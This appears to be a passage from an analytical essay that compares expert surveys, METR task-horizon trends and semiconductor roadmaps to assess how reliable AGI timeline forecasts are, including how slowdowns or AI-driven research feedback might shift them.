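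A 2015 study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, cited in a review by Sarma and colleagues, found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they made the forecast. The study had limited data, and the review's summary of it also calls for some caution. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and one chapter mistakenly attributes Müller and Bostrom's definition to the AI Impacts survey.

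For several years, EUV lithography followed the same pattern, and the expected wait stayed at six or seven years. In recent AI surveys, by contrast, the expected wait has shrunk. In the AI Impacts series it fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in the latest round, a drop of 27 years in only eight. On Metaculus it fell from about 50 years to seven.

These revisions don't prove that the newest dates are right. If AI passes the Metaculus tests in 2033, the 2020 forecast was 37 years too late, and if it passes them in 2070, the 2026 forecast is 37 years too early. How much forecasts seem to have changed also depends on which ones are compared. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave 2040 to 2050, and the latest AI Impacts figure, 2042, is within that range even though it is for a harder milestone. Someone comparing only those two surveys would conclude that researchers had barely changed their minds.

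Small changes in a question's wording shift forecasts more than a decade of news does. In the latest AI Impacts round, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2042, but every occupation only by 2098. Since an occupation consists of tasks, a gap of 56 years makes little sense as a forecast of technology. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 round, the blogger Zvi found it incredible that AI could do everything better than people, including AI research, and then leave jobs unautomated for generations. AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the gap. The respondents may have considered whether society would allow full automation, but their answers still give reason to doubt that they had a precise date in mind for either event.

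The sample is also a problem. About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. They know the most about unreleased models, but they also have the strongest financial interest in predicting early dates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their median date of 2050 assumes that this happens. Combining the two answers gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by the late 2050s. Half of the conditional forecast lies between 2039 and 2065, a range of 26 years.

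The same experts answered a question about the near future, which makes their assumptions easier to check. They expected AI to reach an 80% task horizon of eight hours in 2030, compared with 2028 for the institute's superforecasters. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best model's horizon was 1.5 hours, so eight hours was 2.4 doublings away. Even at 196 days a doubling, the slowest of METR's trends, AI would reach it in the summer of 2027. The experts therefore expected a sharp slowdown or gave the trend little weight. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts and superforecasters had already underestimated progress on three benchmarks.

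Experts have not consistently revised their forecasts of advanced AI in one direction, so moving every date earlier may not make them more accurate. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters and finds that they generally moved towards earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, later ones in 2025 and earlier ones again in early 2026. A forecaster who expects next year's date to be earlier should change this year's, but these reversals make the next revision hard to predict. Lithography experts made a similar correction when they assumed that chip makers would keep beating the ITRS, but they made it just as the bias disappeared.

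Another reason the AI Futures dates are hard to score is that they assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, as the group has stated explicitly since August 2026. If a government slowed AI companies down and the automated coder arrived in 2032, the forecast of 2028 would not count as wrong. Like the ITRS "requirements", it describes what could happen under a condition, without predicting that the condition will hold.

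### Slowdown and feedback

Extrapolating from recent trends is a reasonable starting point for forecasting AI over the next year or two. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and model performance has improved with it in a regular way over several orders of magnitude, even though critics have repeatedly expected this to stop.

The trend is harder to sustain over longer periods. Two more years at that pace would mean 16 to 36 times as much computing power per model, and ten more years would mean at least a million times as much. Astral Codex Ten predicts a shortage of computing power around 2028. Training data may also run short. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the available stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032, though artificial data might replace it.

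A slowdown delays a milestone only if it starts before the milestone is reached. If the task horizon doubles every 196 days until the start of 2028 and half as fast after that, it reaches 2,000 hours in early 2032 instead of early 2030. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it passes 2,000 hours in late 2027, before the slowdown starts.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence at any scale, because they lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan. He wants to replace them with systems that learn abstract representations by observing the world. On this view, extrapolating METR's trend is like extrapolating processor clock speed in 2001. Yet in October 2024 LeCun expected human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", with a chance of much longer. The early end of his range overlaps with the dates given by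 forecasters who trust the trend, so they disagree about the method as much as about the year.

Other forecasters expect progress to accelerate because AI will do more and more of the research that improves AI. In a model by Tom Davidson, a researcher on the economics of AI, even partial automation speeds up later progress, and AI could go from slightly helping researchers to replacing them within a few years. The next table shows why this feedback affects long-range forecasts more than short-range ones. It starts from 12 hours and a first doubling of 196 days, and each later doubling takes 10% more or less time than the one before.

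| Length of each doubling | Time to one working month | Time to one working year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 2.3 years | 5.5 years |
| Constant | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 10% shorter than the last | 1.8 years | 2.9 years |

The assumptions give dates about seven months apart for the first threshold and more than two and a half years apart for the second. Nobody could tell from a few noisy measurements which assumption is right. If each doubling keeps taking 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 5.4 years, so the formula gives a date in 2031 even for a milestone that requires an infinite horizon. The formula must fail before then, but a forecaster can get a very early date from it without noticing how much that date depends on the assumed acceleration.

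There is some evidence of the first stage of feedback. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Epoch AI (2026) studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, using language models to estimate how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days contained work estimated to take more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

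Faster research may not speed up progress if the remaining problems also get harder. For decades chip makers had a mild form of this loop, since engineers designed each generation of chips with software that ran on the previous one, yet transistor counts still doubled at a fairly steady rate. Sarma and colleagues note that more automation may be necessary just to maintain the present pace. AI research also requires computing power for experiments, which automating the researchers does not supply. According to Astral Codex Ten, nobody knows how fast AI would progress with abundant talent and scarce computing power.

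### Known solutions and red cells

AI companies publish no table like the ITRS's, but one can sort the main requirements for advanced AI by the same colours, from white, where a solution exists, to red, where none is known.

| Requirement | Likely colour | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power for the next year or two | White | Companies have budgeted for chips and data centres and know how to build them |
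| Long software tasks with results that are cheap to check | White or yellow | Training by trial and reward works where a program can score the answer |
| New training data | Yellow | Artificial data helps, but may not fully replace human text |
| Research judgement | Yellow or red | Early tests put Claude Opus 5 level with experts where answers are checkable, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful |
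| Lasting memory and learning on the job | Red | Present models rely on written notes, which may not be enough |

The first row most resembles a near-term roadmap entry. Sarma and colleagues put yearly AI infrastructure spending by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion, based on plans for 2025, and Tom's Hardware (2026) put the four companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at about $725 billion. As with Intel's factories, companies that have spent this much will work hard to keep their dates. The spending is weaker evidence that AGI is near, since each company may invest mainly because it fears falling behind the others. More computing power can also arrive on time without producing the expected result, just as smaller transistors arrived without faster clock speeds.

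The lower rows resemble heat-assisted disk drives or quantum error correction in their early years. Halstead thinks that an automated coder may not arrive until AI has more reliable judgement and better alignment (the tendency to do what its developers intend), and that these may improve more slowly than technical skill. If so, the uplift trend would fit the data well for years, then slow just before the milestone.

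In the Cybernews poll, 52% of researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19% were sure current methods were enough. But 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% held both views, so they believed the breakthrough had already happened or would happen within five years. Disk-drive makers made similar forecasts about HAMR for almost a decade.

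A target in a red cell can still be met, as the DRAM makers' half-pitch targets showed. AI companies may also have several ways around the problem of memory, such as longer inputs, better notes or models that keep learning after release. They would have fewer options if LeCun is right that the whole approach is unsuitable. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more to see whether the resulting models get better at unfamiliar problems as well as benchmarks.
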